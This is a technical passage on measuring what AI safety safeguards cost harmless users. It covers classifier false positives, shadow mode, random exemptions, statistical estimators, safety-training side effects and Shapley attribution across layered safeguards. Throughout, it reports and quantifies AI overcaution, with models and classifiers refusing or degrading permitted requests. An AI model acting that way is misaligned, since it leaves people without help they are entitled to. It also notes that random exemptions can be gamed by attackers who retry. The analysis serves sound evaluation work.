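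OpenAI's early partners reported different measures of the classifier's performance. According to Newsroom America, reviewers at the company fal confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is a measure of precision at a strict threshold. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, a rate that depends partly on the company's rules for banning people. SafetyKit measured recall and found that the tool detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These results don't contradict each other, but they can't replace a false-positive rate.

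Live flags also can't be used to measure recall, because nobody reviews the images that the classifier passes. Measuring recall takes a test set with known answers, which OpenAI built with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that, in those results, the main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups reported. An overall average would have hidden this gap. False positives can be just as uneven. A classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests might block a virologist every day without ever affecting most people.

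### The missing answer

Even if the labels are perfect and the company knows exactly which interventions were mistakes, it still doesn't know what they cost. The log contains the full model's answer only for requests that the classifier passed, where the cost is zero. When the classifier stopped a request, the log contains a refusal or a fallback answer, whose value is V₁(x) in the cost formula, but V₀(x), the value of the answer the user would otherwise have received, is missing.

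The company can't use V₀ from the requests that passed as an estimate for those that were stopped, because the classifier selected which ones to stop. Comparing diverted benchmark tasks with the rest fails for the same reason. The company has four main ways to estimate V₀ for the stopped requests.

In **shadow mode**, the safeguard runs on live traffic and records its decisions but doesn't act on them. Every user gets the full answer, so V₀ is available even for requests that the safeguard would have stopped. Shadow mode also gives the trigger rate in real use before the safeguard affects any user. It can't measure V₁, because nobody receives the refusal or fallback answer, and it doesn't show how users or attackers would respond to being stopped.

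Running a safeguard in shadow mode, where it records its decisions without enforcing them, lets through requests that should be blocked. A company can't responsibly do this with its only protection against bioweapons advice. It is safer to keep the old safeguard active and run the new version in shadow mode. The company can then measure the requests that the new version would stop and the old one allows. But requests that the old version stops and the new one would allow still don't get full answers, and these are the ones on which a narrower classifier is supposed to help.

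A company can use offline replay to estimate how much answer quality is lost on each blocked request. It runs blocked requests from the log on the unguarded model in a sealed environment, and graders compare the results with what the users actually received. This works best for single questions. A coding agent's request depends on files and servers that have since changed, and a grader can only guess what the user would have done with the answer.

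Replay also requires the company to have kept the request. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to help identify false positives. It promised not to train models on the data and to log all human access to it. With Fable 5.1, it let eligible business customers opt for no retention and announced a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud, where the customer does any human review by default. Both options protect privacy but will leave Anthropic with fewer business requests to replay. Replaying harmful requests also produces the exploits or protocols that the classifier was there to prevent. Graders should sort the requests first, replay only those that look harmless, and delete anything that turns out to be dangerous.

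Random exemptions identify more about an intervention's cost than any other method in this section. The service lets a small random share of flagged requests through to the full model. Because the exemptions are random, the exempt and non-exempt groups are alike on average, and the difference in their outcomes estimates the cost directly. Both groups come from real users, so the comparison also captures what users do next.

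Randomly exempting flagged requests from a safeguard is defensible only where a wrong exemption would do little harm, for example on requests with low risk scores or from verified professionals. Attackers can also exploit random exemptions by retrying. If every flagged attempt has a 2% chance of exemption, someone who tries 100 times gets through at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Drawing once per account and keeping the result fixed removes the benefit of retrying, although someone with many accounts still gets many draws. Blocking harmless requests at random would make users worse off for the sake of measurement and would need their consent.

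**Threshold comparisons.** Many classifiers produce a score and fire when it reaches a fixed value. Requests just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, yet only those above it meet the safeguard. Economists call the comparison a regression discontinuity. The estimate is

cost at the threshold = average value just below − average value just above

Suppose a classifier triggers a fallback answer for any request that scores 0.80 or higher. Harmless requests scoring between 0.78 and 0.80 get normal answers with an average value of 0.86, and those scoring between 0.80 and 0.82 get fallback answers with an average value of 0.71. The difference is 0.15. If the average value would have fallen by 0.01 between these two groups even without the classifier, then the classifier lowers the value of answers at the threshold by about 0.14.

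This method exposes nobody to extra risk, because the safeguard works as usual. But it measures only borderline cases, and a harmless request that scores 0.99 may lose far more or far less than 0.14. The method also fails if people can steer their scores. Anthropic's help page advises users to edit a flagged message before retrying, so some of the requests just under a threshold will be second attempts from unusually persistent people. A pile-up of requests right below the threshold is a warning sign of this. In a two-stage system like Fable 5.1's cyber check, the analyst needs the combined verdict that determines whether a request is blocked, since the score of one stage may not change sharply where the blocking starts.

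### Weighting the exempted requests

A company that uses random exemptions will probably exempt the kinds of request it considers safe more often than others. A simple average over the exempted requests then gives those kinds too much weight. The standard correction is inverse-propensity weighting, which weights each exempted request by one divided by its probability of exemption, so that it also represents similar requests that weren't exempted.

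For *n* harmless flagged requests, let eᵢ be the probability that the service exempts request *i*. Let Dᵢ be 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't, and let Yᵢ be the value of the answer. The estimated average value without the safeguard is

V̂₀ = (1/n) · Σ Dᵢ Yᵢ / eᵢ

Suppose there are 1,000 such requests. The service exempts 10% of the 800 programming questions and 5% of the 200 security questions. The 80 exempted programming answers are worth 0.9 on average, and the 10 exempted security answers 0.6. The simple average of the 90 answers is 0.867. The weighted estimate is

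V̂₀ = (80 × 0.9 / 0.10 + 10 × 0.6 / 0.05) / 1,000 = (720 + 120) / 1,000 = 0.84

which is correct, because programming questions make up 80% of the flagged requests and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. If fallback answers to the same mix of questions are worth 0.70, each false positive costs 0.14.

Weighting is right on average but erratic in small samples, since each exempted security question counts 20 times. If chance exempts 15 of them instead of 10, the estimate jumps to 0.90. A doubly robust estimator reduces this problem by starting from a prediction mᵢ of what each answer would be worth, perhaps from offline replay, and using the exempted requests only to correct it:

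V̂₀ = (1/n) · Σ [ mᵢ + Dᵢ (Yᵢ − mᵢ) / eᵢ ]

Suppose the predictions are 0.85 for programming and 0.70 for security, both somewhat wrong. Their average over the 1,000 requests is 0.82. In the unlucky draw, the programming answers add 80 × 0.05 / 0.10 / 1,000 = 0.04, and the security answers subtract 15 × 0.10 / 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.03. The result is 0.83, much closer to the truth than 0.90. The method gets its name because the estimate is right on average if either the probabilities or the predictions are right.

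Neither formula can help when a filter always stops the same requests. If the service never exempts security questions, eᵢ = 0 for all 200 of them, and collecting more data will never produce an exempted answer from that group. The weighted sum then comes to 0.72 because it counts those answers as 0. A common variant, which divides by the total weight of the exempted requests, gives 0.90 because it treats security questions as if they were programming questions. The doubly robust formula gives 0.86, but it relies on the prediction of 0.70 for security questions, with no exempted answers to correct it.

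Ordinary logs have this defect for every blocked request, because a classifier with a fixed threshold blocks every request that crosses it. Without exemptions or replays, the logs can only put bounds on the cost. If an answer can be worth anything from 0 to 1, the true average in the example is between 0.72 and 0.92. With a fallback worth 0.70, the cost of a false positive is between 0.02 and 0.22. This range is wide, but it is more informative than a single number that depends on a hidden assumption.

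### Constitutional Classifiers in production

Published production figures usually cover only extra refusals and extra computing. The best-known are for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, above all about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) reports that the classifiers raised refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

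Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described the successor a year later in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). It judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it, whereas the first version examined questions and answers separately. It also has two stages, a probe that needs little compute followed by a classifier that needs more, and Anthropic modelled Fable 5.1's cyber check on this design. The refusal rate on production traffic was 0.05%. The system used one-fortieth as much compute as a version that ran the classifier on everything, which leaves an overhead of roughly 1%.

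In terms of the cost-per-request formula, the successor lowered both t · c̄, the loss from interventions, and k, the burden on every request. Consider a million requests at an invented price of one cent of computing each:

| | Refusals | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | 3,800 | $2,370 |
| Successor (2026) | 500 | about $100 |

The refusal figures measure slightly different things. An increase in refusals excludes requests the model would have declined anyway, so it is close to a marginal cost. A refusal rate may include those requests, and it also includes correct blocks. The successor's marginal cost to harmless users is therefore probably below 0.05%.

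The 0.05% is a share of queries and Fable 5's figure of under 5% is a share of sessions, so the two don't conflict. A classifier that fires independently on 0.05% of requests would fire at least once in about 4.9% of 100-request sessions. The two systems aren't necessarily equally intrusive, though. Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards much broader at launch, sending most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, and the session figure isn't enough to calculate how often they fire per request.

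### What users do after a block

Even a perfect estimate of the lost answer would leave out what the user does next. Many people rephrase, as Anthropic advises them to. If the second attempt succeeds, the log records one block and one good answer, and the user has lost only the time between attempts. If it takes five attempts, the log may record four blocks, which look like four losses although the user wanted one answer. Analysts can partly correct for this by treating similar requests from the same user within a few minutes as one task.

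Users who give up are harder to detect, because a user who goes silent after a fallback answer may have found it good enough or may have gone elsewhere. Some users complain through Anthropic's feedback button, but they are unlikely to be typical.

Users who leave the service can make a safeguard look better. In the invented week above, 160 of 2,000 users met the classifier. If 40 of them cancel and everyone else carries on as before, the next week's rate falls from 8% to 6.1% (120 of 1,960), even though the classifier hasn't changed. The company can measure this effect by exempting randomly chosen accounts, keeping each account's assignment fixed, and comparing how many exempt and non-exempt users are still active a month later. It has to count everyone it originally assigned, including those who left.

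Traffic logs leave out people who decide not to use the model. For example, Anthropic says it doesn't currently recommend Fable models for professional biology research and drug development. A biologist who follows that advice sends no requests, so an analysis of Fable's traffic would miss them, though a survey of biologists could reach them.

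## Refusals that training builds into the model

A company can measure how much a classifier reduces performance by turning it off or by replaying the requests it stopped, but it can't turn off a refusal that the model learned in training. That training may also have changed how well the model solves equations or writes code. V₀(x), the value of the answer without the safeguard, therefore has to come from a different model, and any other difference between the two models affects the estimate.

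### Side effects of safety training

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed how large these side effects can be. They trained two copies of s1.1-32B, an open model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, on 1,000 safety examples each. One copy learned from direct refusals, each preceded by a short, fixed piece of reasoning. The other learned from SafeChain, a dataset with long reasoning in every example.

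| Version | Average accuracy on three maths and science tests (%) | Harmful answers to harmful questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| With direct refusals added | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| With SafeChain added | 56.3 | 30.8 |

The direct refusals lowered accuracy by 30.9 points, more than the model had gained from reasoning training. The test questions were ordinary maths and science problems, so a model that had only learned to decline harmful requests would have kept its score. The short reasoning in the examples may be the cause, since a model trained on 1,000 of them may start to reason less about everything. Training another copy on harmless questions with equally short reasoning would have tested this. The loss also depended on the model. SafeChain lowered the science score of a similar model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1,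 by only one point, but that model still gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time.

These figures describe early methods. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several later ones, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead correct each training step by removing the part of a safety-improving change that would worsen the model's reasoning. They report that this effectively eliminates the safety tax in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters.

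Sun and colleagues define the tax as

safety tax = max(0, J₀ − J₁)

where J₀ and J₁ are the model's average scores on harmless reasoning tasks before and after safety training. Cutting the figure off at zero creates a small bias. If the training has no effect and the measured difference has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the tax will average about 0.8 points over many tests, because errors in one direction count and errors in the other don't. The plain difference J₀ − J₁ would average zero.

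### Choosing a baseline

Each model that could stand in for "the same model without the safeguard" distorts the comparison in its own way.

| Baseline | What distorts the comparison |
|---|---|
| The raw model, before it learned to follow instructions | It often can't hold a coherent conversation, so the gap includes everything that later training taught |
| The model just before safety training | The gap includes side effects of the safety data's length, format and language |
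| A "helpful-only" model, trained to help without refusing | Its other training may differ, and it may still have learned some caution |
| A copy of the finished model, edited so that it rarely refuses | The edit can damage other abilities, and other effects of safety training remain in both versions |
| The finished model, with and without an added adjustment | The gap measures only the addition, not the refusals already in the weights |
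| Two models trained alike except for the safety data | The gap applies to one training recipe, and something else has to fill the place of the safety data |

The helpful-only model is a less ideal baseline than it sounds. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) point out in *Who Pays More for Safety?* that companies don't release such models and typically build them as adversarial tools, not as clean control groups. A company that has one could still run the comparison internally and publish how the two training runs differed. Outsiders mostly have to use edited copies of open models or train a matched pair themselves, which is expensive.

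### How over-refusal tests work

Testers need harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse. XSTest has 250 of these, written by hand in ten categories. One typical prompt is a routine programming question about how to kill a Python process. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model with few restrictions write harmful prompts and turn each one into five harmless prompts that sound similar. Three other models voted on whether the results were safe, and 80,000 prompts passed. A harder subset, OR-Bench-Hard, contains the prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused.

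Selecting prompts that models refused also selects harmful prompts that the vote passed by mistake. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of prompts were harmful before the vote, about 1.8% of those that pass would be harmful. That would be 180 of every 10,000 passing prompts. If leading models refused 90% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the rest, they would refuse 162 harmful prompts and 491 harmless ones, so without further checks about a quarter of the hard set would deserve a refusal. Some prompts in the set are debatable, such as one that asks for historical examples of homemade explosives and how people made them.

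Jordan ran both tests in August 2026 and reported them in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026). The table shows only refusals the models wrote themselves, leaving out blocks by external classifiers.

| Model | XSTest (% refused) | OR-Bench-Hard (% refused) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 9.9 |
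| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 |

XSTest is no longer hard enough to distinguish these models, since 0.4% is a single prompt. It also agrees poorly with newer tests. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates fresh borderline questions, ranks models similarly to OR-Bench, but its scores correlate weakly and negatively with XSTest scores.

Excluding the classifier's blocks from the refusal count makes the most difference for Opus 5. The model refused 6.2% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts and its classifier blocked another 17.4%, so a tester who counted every missing answer would report 23.6% and might attribute all of it to the model's training. The model might have refused some of the blocked prompts itself, so without the classifier, it would have refused between 6.2% and 23.6%. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) had the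 same problem with biology prompts. They found that 99.8% of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same policy code, and concluded that the refusals are best attributed to the service through which users reach the model, not to its weights.

None of these percentages is a refusal rate for ordinary use. Cui and colleagues note that random prompts from standard datasets yield very few refusals, which is why they had to manufacture borderline ones. If *s* is the share of real requests that resemble the test prompts and *r* is the refusal rate on the test, and the model answers everything else, then

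refusal rate in ordinary use = s · r

If one request in 200 resembled those in OR-Bench-Hard (a made-up figure), Gemini 3.1 Pro's 19.3% refusal rate on that benchmark would amount to about one refusal per thousand requests overall. The model could still be very frustrating for someone whose job consists of borderline questions.

### Safety Cost in six languages

A refusal count also misses answers that safety training made worse without removing them. Yoon and colleagues tried to capture both losses by comparing four open models with edited copies that rarely refuse. They drew 100 prompts each from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and translated them from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini then judged which of the two answers was more helpful, seeing each pair twice with the order swapped. Its instructions told it not to reward refusals or moralizing.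 They define

Safety Cost = probability that the judge prefers the edited copy's answer

| Model | English (%) | Average of the other five languages (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4 | 39.4 | +10.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 |

The name "Safety Cost" is misleading, because the measure is a win rate, where 50% means neither version is better. Gemma's 17.5% in English means the judge strongly preferred the safety-trained model. Damage from the editing may explain part of this. On ordinary multilingual tasks, Gemma's average fell from 66.0% to 62.2% after editing, while Llama's barely changed. But Qwen3's average fell about as much as Gemma's, and its edited copy still won more than half of the English comparisons. These win rates therefore can't be read as losses of value or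 put into the formula for c(x).

The differences between languages are more informative, as long as the editing harms every language about equally. Yoon and colleagues checked this with 300 ordinary instructions that shouldn't provoke a refusal. On these, the gap between English and the other languages fell from 19.3 points to 6.2 for Gemma and from 10.9 to −0.1 for Qwen2.5, so most of the gap is specific to requests that sound dangerous. Comparing only answers of similar length left gaps of 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese agreed with the judge on 88–93% of the pairs where both picked a winner.

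Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training consistently reduces performance more in other languages than in English. Their averages support this for Gemma and Qwen2.5 but not for Llama, and show the opposite for Qwen3. The researchers attribute Qwen3's result to its safety training failing to engage outside English. That explanation looks weak, because the safety-trained Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of attack prompts in English and to between 3.5% and 10.2% in the other languages.

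The researchers also trained two models from Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 60,000 multilingual examples. They then trained one on 20,000 more ordinary examples and the other on 20,000 English safety examples. The model without safety data won 57.9% of the English comparisons and between 39.5% and 43.8% in four other languages. The researchers left out Korean because the small models wrote it poorly. This is better evidence of a real loss in English, since neither model had been edited. It also suggests that editing didn't create Qwen3's unusual pattern. It can't confirm the gaps for Gemma and Qwen2.5, because the experiment used only Qwen3.

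Comparing Gemma's extra refusals in a language with its extra Safety Cost shows how much of the gap comes from refusals. The table gives both in points relative to English. A model's refusals here are those it makes beyond the ones its edited copy makes.

| Test | Vietnamese: refusals | Vietnamese: Safety Cost | Korean: refusals | Korean: Safety Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench-Hard | +31 | +30.0 | +11 | +17.5 |
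| OR-Bench | +7 | +18.2 | +5 | +25.5 |
| XSTest | +6 | +12.0 | −3 | +17.2 |

On OR-Bench-Hard, refusals account for most of the difference in Safety Cost, and in Vietnamese the increase in refusals nearly matches the increase in Safety Cost. On the easier tests, Safety Cost rises much more than refusals do. On XSTest, Gemma refused slightly less in Korean than in English, yet its Safety Cost was 17.2 points higher in Korean. The rest of the increase must come from answers that the judge found less helpful.

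When both versions answered, a second model sorted the judge's reasons for its preference. The most common were that the better answer was easier to act on or more comprehensive. In one example about testing security cameras, both versions gave sensible checklists, but the edited copy's had 14 steps and the safety-trained model's had ten. The missing steps have no obvious connection to safety training, and a single pair could easily be chance, so the evidence for a hidden loss of quality is the pattern across hundreds of comparisons.

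### A safeguard with adjustable strength

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) built a safeguard that changes behaviour much as training does but can be turned up, down or off. They trained a small adapter on stories and advice that follow Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out the values it wants Claude to have. They then subtracted a second adapter, trained on similar documents about careful work with no moral content, to cancel the effects of the writing style. One version of the result changes the model's weights, and the other its internal activations. Setting the strength to 0 restores the original model, so comparing strengths 0 and 1 is a true ablation of the adapter.

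Lowet and Kurzeja report that refusals of harmless requests rise by 10–18 points at strength 1. That range fits the average of their two refusal tests, about 14 points for either adapter, but doesn't fit either test alone. The table averages three training runs on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. A partial refusal counts as half a refusal.

| Test | Original model (%) | Change with activation adapter (points) | Change with weight adapter (points) |
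|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, refusals | 5.0 | +20.8 | +19.3 |
| OR-Bench-Hard, refusals | 76.4 | +6.3 | +8.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.8 | −2.9 | −4.2 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.2 | −4.6 | −2.2 |
| Coding (BigCodeBench) | 45.8 | −7.7 | −20.8 |
| Tool use (BFCL) | 78.3 | −13.1 | −14.3 |

Refusals rose by fewer percentage points on OR-Bench-Hard than on XSTest, but the original model already refused 76.4% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts, so the rise there could be at most 23.6 points. Averaged over both adapters, the net loss was about 21% of the answers the model used to give on XSTest and about 31% on OR-Bench-Hard. Single runs varied widely, from 8 points fewer refusals on OR-Bench-Hard to 35 points more on XSTest, so an estimate from one training run would be unreliable.

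Knowledge and mathematics scores fell little. The mathematics test used only 200 questions, and most of its individual results are compatible with no loss. But the weight adapter removed almost half of the original coding score. Refusals can account for some of that kind of loss, because a coding benchmark records them as failures. When Lowet and Kurzeja trained weight adapters directly on the finished chat model, the model often refused coding tasks.

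The add-on trained on careful work is a useful control because its documents contained no moral lessons. Its activation version still lowered tool use by 33 points in all three runs, so much of the damage to tool use probably comes from training on this kind of prose, and the subtraction removed only part of it. The Safety Tax experiment had no such control.

### From refusals to partial answers

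All of these tests are harder to interpret when a model answers only partly, which OpenAI began to train for deliberately with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains that earlier models learned to comply or refuse according to what the user seemed to intend. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full details in response to a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

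The newer training judges the answer instead. A model can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse while explaining why and offering alternatives. Its reward is

r = h · s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how well it follows the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores h = 1 and s = 0.1, a general overview scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. The rewards are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the overview. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move in research from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives.

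To test the change, OpenAI trained two models that differed only in the style of safety training and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Yuan and colleagues report that the new style made answers to dual-use prompts safer and answers in general more helpful, with similar safety on malicious prompts. Both models had safety training, so the experiment measures the benefit of switching styles but not how much safety training lowers performance overall. The helpfulness scores also cover only answers that the grader considered safe, so the two models' averages can cover different prompts. For example, if o3's full answer about fireworks counts as unsafe, it drops out of o3's average, while GPT-5's refusal with safety advice stays in GPT-5's.

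Partial answers are common elsewhere too. Weidener and colleagues found a pattern of hedged, partial help on dual-use biology prompts in nine of 18 leading models. How much this matters depends on what a partial answer is worth. Suppose that an old model fully answers 80 of 100 harmless borderline prompts and refuses 20, while a new one fully answers 70, partly answers 25 and refuses five. If a full answer is worth 1 and a partial answer v, the new model is better for users when

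70 + 25v > 80

or when v is above 0.4. A general overview may be worth more than that to a student and almost nothing to an engineer who needs one specific number, but the refusal count falls from 20 to five for both.

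## Dividing the cost among several safeguards

An ablation changes one safeguard and leaves the others alone, so its result depends on which others are in place. Two testers can therefore report different but correct performance costs for the same classifier if its accompanying safeguards differ.

In an invented example, safeguards A and B, each running alone, block 3% and 2% of harmless requests, and the two together block 4%. Then 2% of harmless requests trigger only A, 1% trigger only B, and 1% trigger both. The table shows three ways to assign each safeguard a cost, in blocked requests per hundred.

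| Rule | Cost of A | Cost of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding first | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Adding last | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Shapley share | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |

The adding-first method compares each safeguard with a system that has neither. It suits a company choosing its first safeguard, but the sum of the two results is too high because it counts the shared 1% twice.

Adding a safeguard last gives its marginal cost, measured with the other safeguard already running. The two marginal costs add up to less than the total because neither includes the 1% of requests that both safeguards block. This can mislead badly when safeguards overlap a lot. If A and B blocked the same 3% of requests, each would have a marginal cost of zero, and a company could truthfully call each one free even though users lost 3% of their requests.

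The Shapley share, which takes its name from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides the actual total. Imagine switching the safeguards on one at a time and charging each for the extra blocks that appear at its turn. If A goes first, A pays 3 and B pays 1. If B goes first, each pays 2. Averaging over the two orders gives 2.5 for A and 1.5 for B. For *n* safeguards, the share of safeguard *i* is

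φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ C(S ∪ {i}) − C(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other safeguards, including the empty set. |S| is the number of safeguards in the set, and C(S) is the cost when only those safeguards are running. *Compositional RL* (2026), a paper on teams of language models, explains the first bracket as the fraction of all possible orders of the safeguards in which the members of S come before *i* and the rest come after.

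The same paper lists four conditions that only this rule meets. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes anything gets zero, and shares calculated for separate problems can be added together. The last condition lets a company calculate shares for coding requests and medical requests separately and then add them.

A Shapley share is useful for dividing responsibility, for example between the teams that maintain each safeguard, but it doesn't predict the effect of any decision. A's share is 2.5%, but removing A saves users 2% if B stays and 3% if B has already been removed.

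Teams often adopt yet another rule by accident through their production logs. If the system stops at the first safeguard that fires, the log attributes the whole block to that safeguard. The log shows 3% for A and 1% for B if A runs first, and 2% for each if B runs first. Moving B ahead of A therefore lowers A's figure by a third, although users notice no difference.

### How many tests each rule needs

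Measuring each safeguard as if it were added first takes one test of the system without safeguards and one with each safeguard by itself. Measuring each as if it were added last takes one test of the full system and one with each safeguard removed. Each method needs *n* + 1 tests for *n* safeguards, while Shapley shares need a test of every combination, or 2ⁿ tests.

| Safeguards | Tests for adding first, or for adding last | Tests for Shapley shares |
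|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 8 | 128 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five parts of a language-model agent. The parts were aids such as tools and memory, not safeguards, but the findings show how much the rules' results can differ. On school maths problems, adding an instruction to plan ahead to the other four parts lowered accuracy from 42% to 24%. The instruction's Shapley value was only −5.7 points, because on average it lowered accuracy less when added to other combinations. Each accuracy comes from 100 questions and is uncertain by eight to ten points either way, so the 18-point drop is a rough figure.

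The main burden of calculating Shapley shares is setting up every combination of safeguards, rather than running more trials. Suppose a company has five safeguards and can run 3,200 trials, and treat each trial as an independent coin flip. If it divides the trials among the six versions needed to measure each safeguard's cost when added last, the standard error of each cost is about 3.1 points. If it divides them among all 32 combinations, the standard error of each Shapley share is about 2.3 points, because every trial helps to estimate every share.

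Safeguards that can only block, and never change the others' inputs, don't require separate versions. The company can run them all in shadow mode on the same requests and record which would have blocked each one. If *k* safeguards would have blocked a request, it assigns each 1/*k* of that block, since each comes first in an equal share of the possible orders. In the example, A gets 2 + ½ and B gets 1 + ½, the same shares as before.

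For other safeguards, the tester has to decide in advance what "off" means. *Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it for an experimental system that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. The system has a language model that acts as a judge of each transaction, a gate that cancels the judge's flag if the cited regulations don't support it, and a fixed rule that flags any transaction linked to a high-risk wallet. When these are off, the judge gives no verdict, the gate lets everything through and the wallet rule never fires.

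On 80 lawful transactions, where every flag is a false positive, the Shapley shares were:

| Component | Share of the false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Wallet rule | +0.444 |
| Judge | +0.179 |
| Gate | −0.130 |
| Total | 0.493 |

The system wrongly flagged about half of these transactions, and the wallet rule accounts for 90% of those false flags. The gate has a negative performance cost because it cancels many of the judge's mistakes. If the gate had been added first, its cost would have been zero, since without the judge it would have had no flags to cancel.

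The shares also depend on settings unrelated to the safeguards' design. Chaughule and colleagues found that the judge gave no verdict in 70% of cases when a short context limit cut off part of the prompt. The gate's share over all 120 test transactions then changed from −0.087 to +0.095.

### Seven safeguards and 100 harmless prompts

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how refusals of harmless requests add up when safeguards run together. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and gave it 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. They counted a prompt as refused if it got no answer, whatever the reason. Without safeguards, the model refused 8 of the 100.

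| Safeguard | Refused when it runs alone | Cost when added first |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | 8 | 0 |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 8 | 0 |
| Probe on an early layer of the model | 15 | 7 |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 20 | 12 |
| Probe on a middle layer | 26 | 18 |
| Separate guard model | 26 | 18 |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 39 | 31 |
| Sum | | 86 |

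The middle-layer probe blocked 26 prompts, but the model would have refused eight of them anyway, so only 18 count toward the probe's performance cost. The early-layer probe blocked seven prompts, and all seven count because the model would have answered them.

If the safeguards worked side by side without affecting each other, the system would refuse every prompt that at least one of them refuses alone. There were 60 such prompts. The assembled system refused all of them plus another 23, for a total of 83. Subtracting the model's own eight refusals leaves an added cost of 75 prompts, which splits up as

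86 − 34 + 23 = 75

The 86 is the sum of each safeguard's cost when it is added first. Overlap removes 34, because several safeguards refuse the same prompts. Interaction adds 23 prompts that are refused when the safeguards run together but that every safeguard let through when it ran alone. A rule based only on measurements of single safeguards cannot assign those 23 to any of them.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also calculate that the system would refuse 81 prompts if the seven safeguards refused independently, slightly fewer than the 83 it did refuse. This comparison understates the interaction because each safeguard's rate includes the model's own refusals, so the calculation counts them seven times. If the model's own refusals are the same eight prompts each time, counting them once lowers the estimate to about 68.

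The likely cause is that two of the safeguards change how the model answers. The system prompt makes the model more inclined to refuse. The voting safeguard makes four copies of the prompt with a tenth of the characters swapped, has the model answer each copy, and returns a refusal if most of the answers are refusals or a non-refusal if most are not. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model refuses when an internal score reaches 10. A harmless prompt scores 5, the system prompt adds 3, and the swapped characters add 3. Either safeguard alone raises the score to 8, so the model still answers, but together they raise it to 11, so the model refuses.

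Alotaibi and Ahmed add that the probes read activations that other safeguards have already altered. That fits less well with their own description of the system, in which the probes examine the raw prompt before the system prompt and the vote take effect. The guard model isn't the main cause either, because without it the system still refused 82 prompts, 26 more than the six remaining safeguards refused between them when run one at a time. A run with only the system prompt and the vote would test the explanation directly, but the paper reports none for harmless prompts.

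The guard model's cost therefore depends heavily on the rule. It adds 18 refusals when added first but only one when added last, raising the total from 82 to 83. Its Shapley share is unknown because the paper gives refusal rates for only ten of the 128 combinations of safeguards. The two text filters run first and blocked none of these prompts, so their shares are zero, and the 32 combinations of the other five safeguards would be enough to calculate the rest.

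It is uncertain how much of this applies to current products. The models are small and old, and the prompts resemble dangerous ones, so an 83% refusal rate is a poor guide to ordinary traffic. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of their filters and probes to block about 1% of general instructions, yet the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of these prompts. The assembled system refused all but two of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, the over-refusal test. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried Llama-2-7b-chat, which refused half of the 100 prompts without any safeguard and all of them with the full set. Because the refusal rate had reached its maximum, they could not measure an interaction.

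### When one safeguard changes what the next one sees

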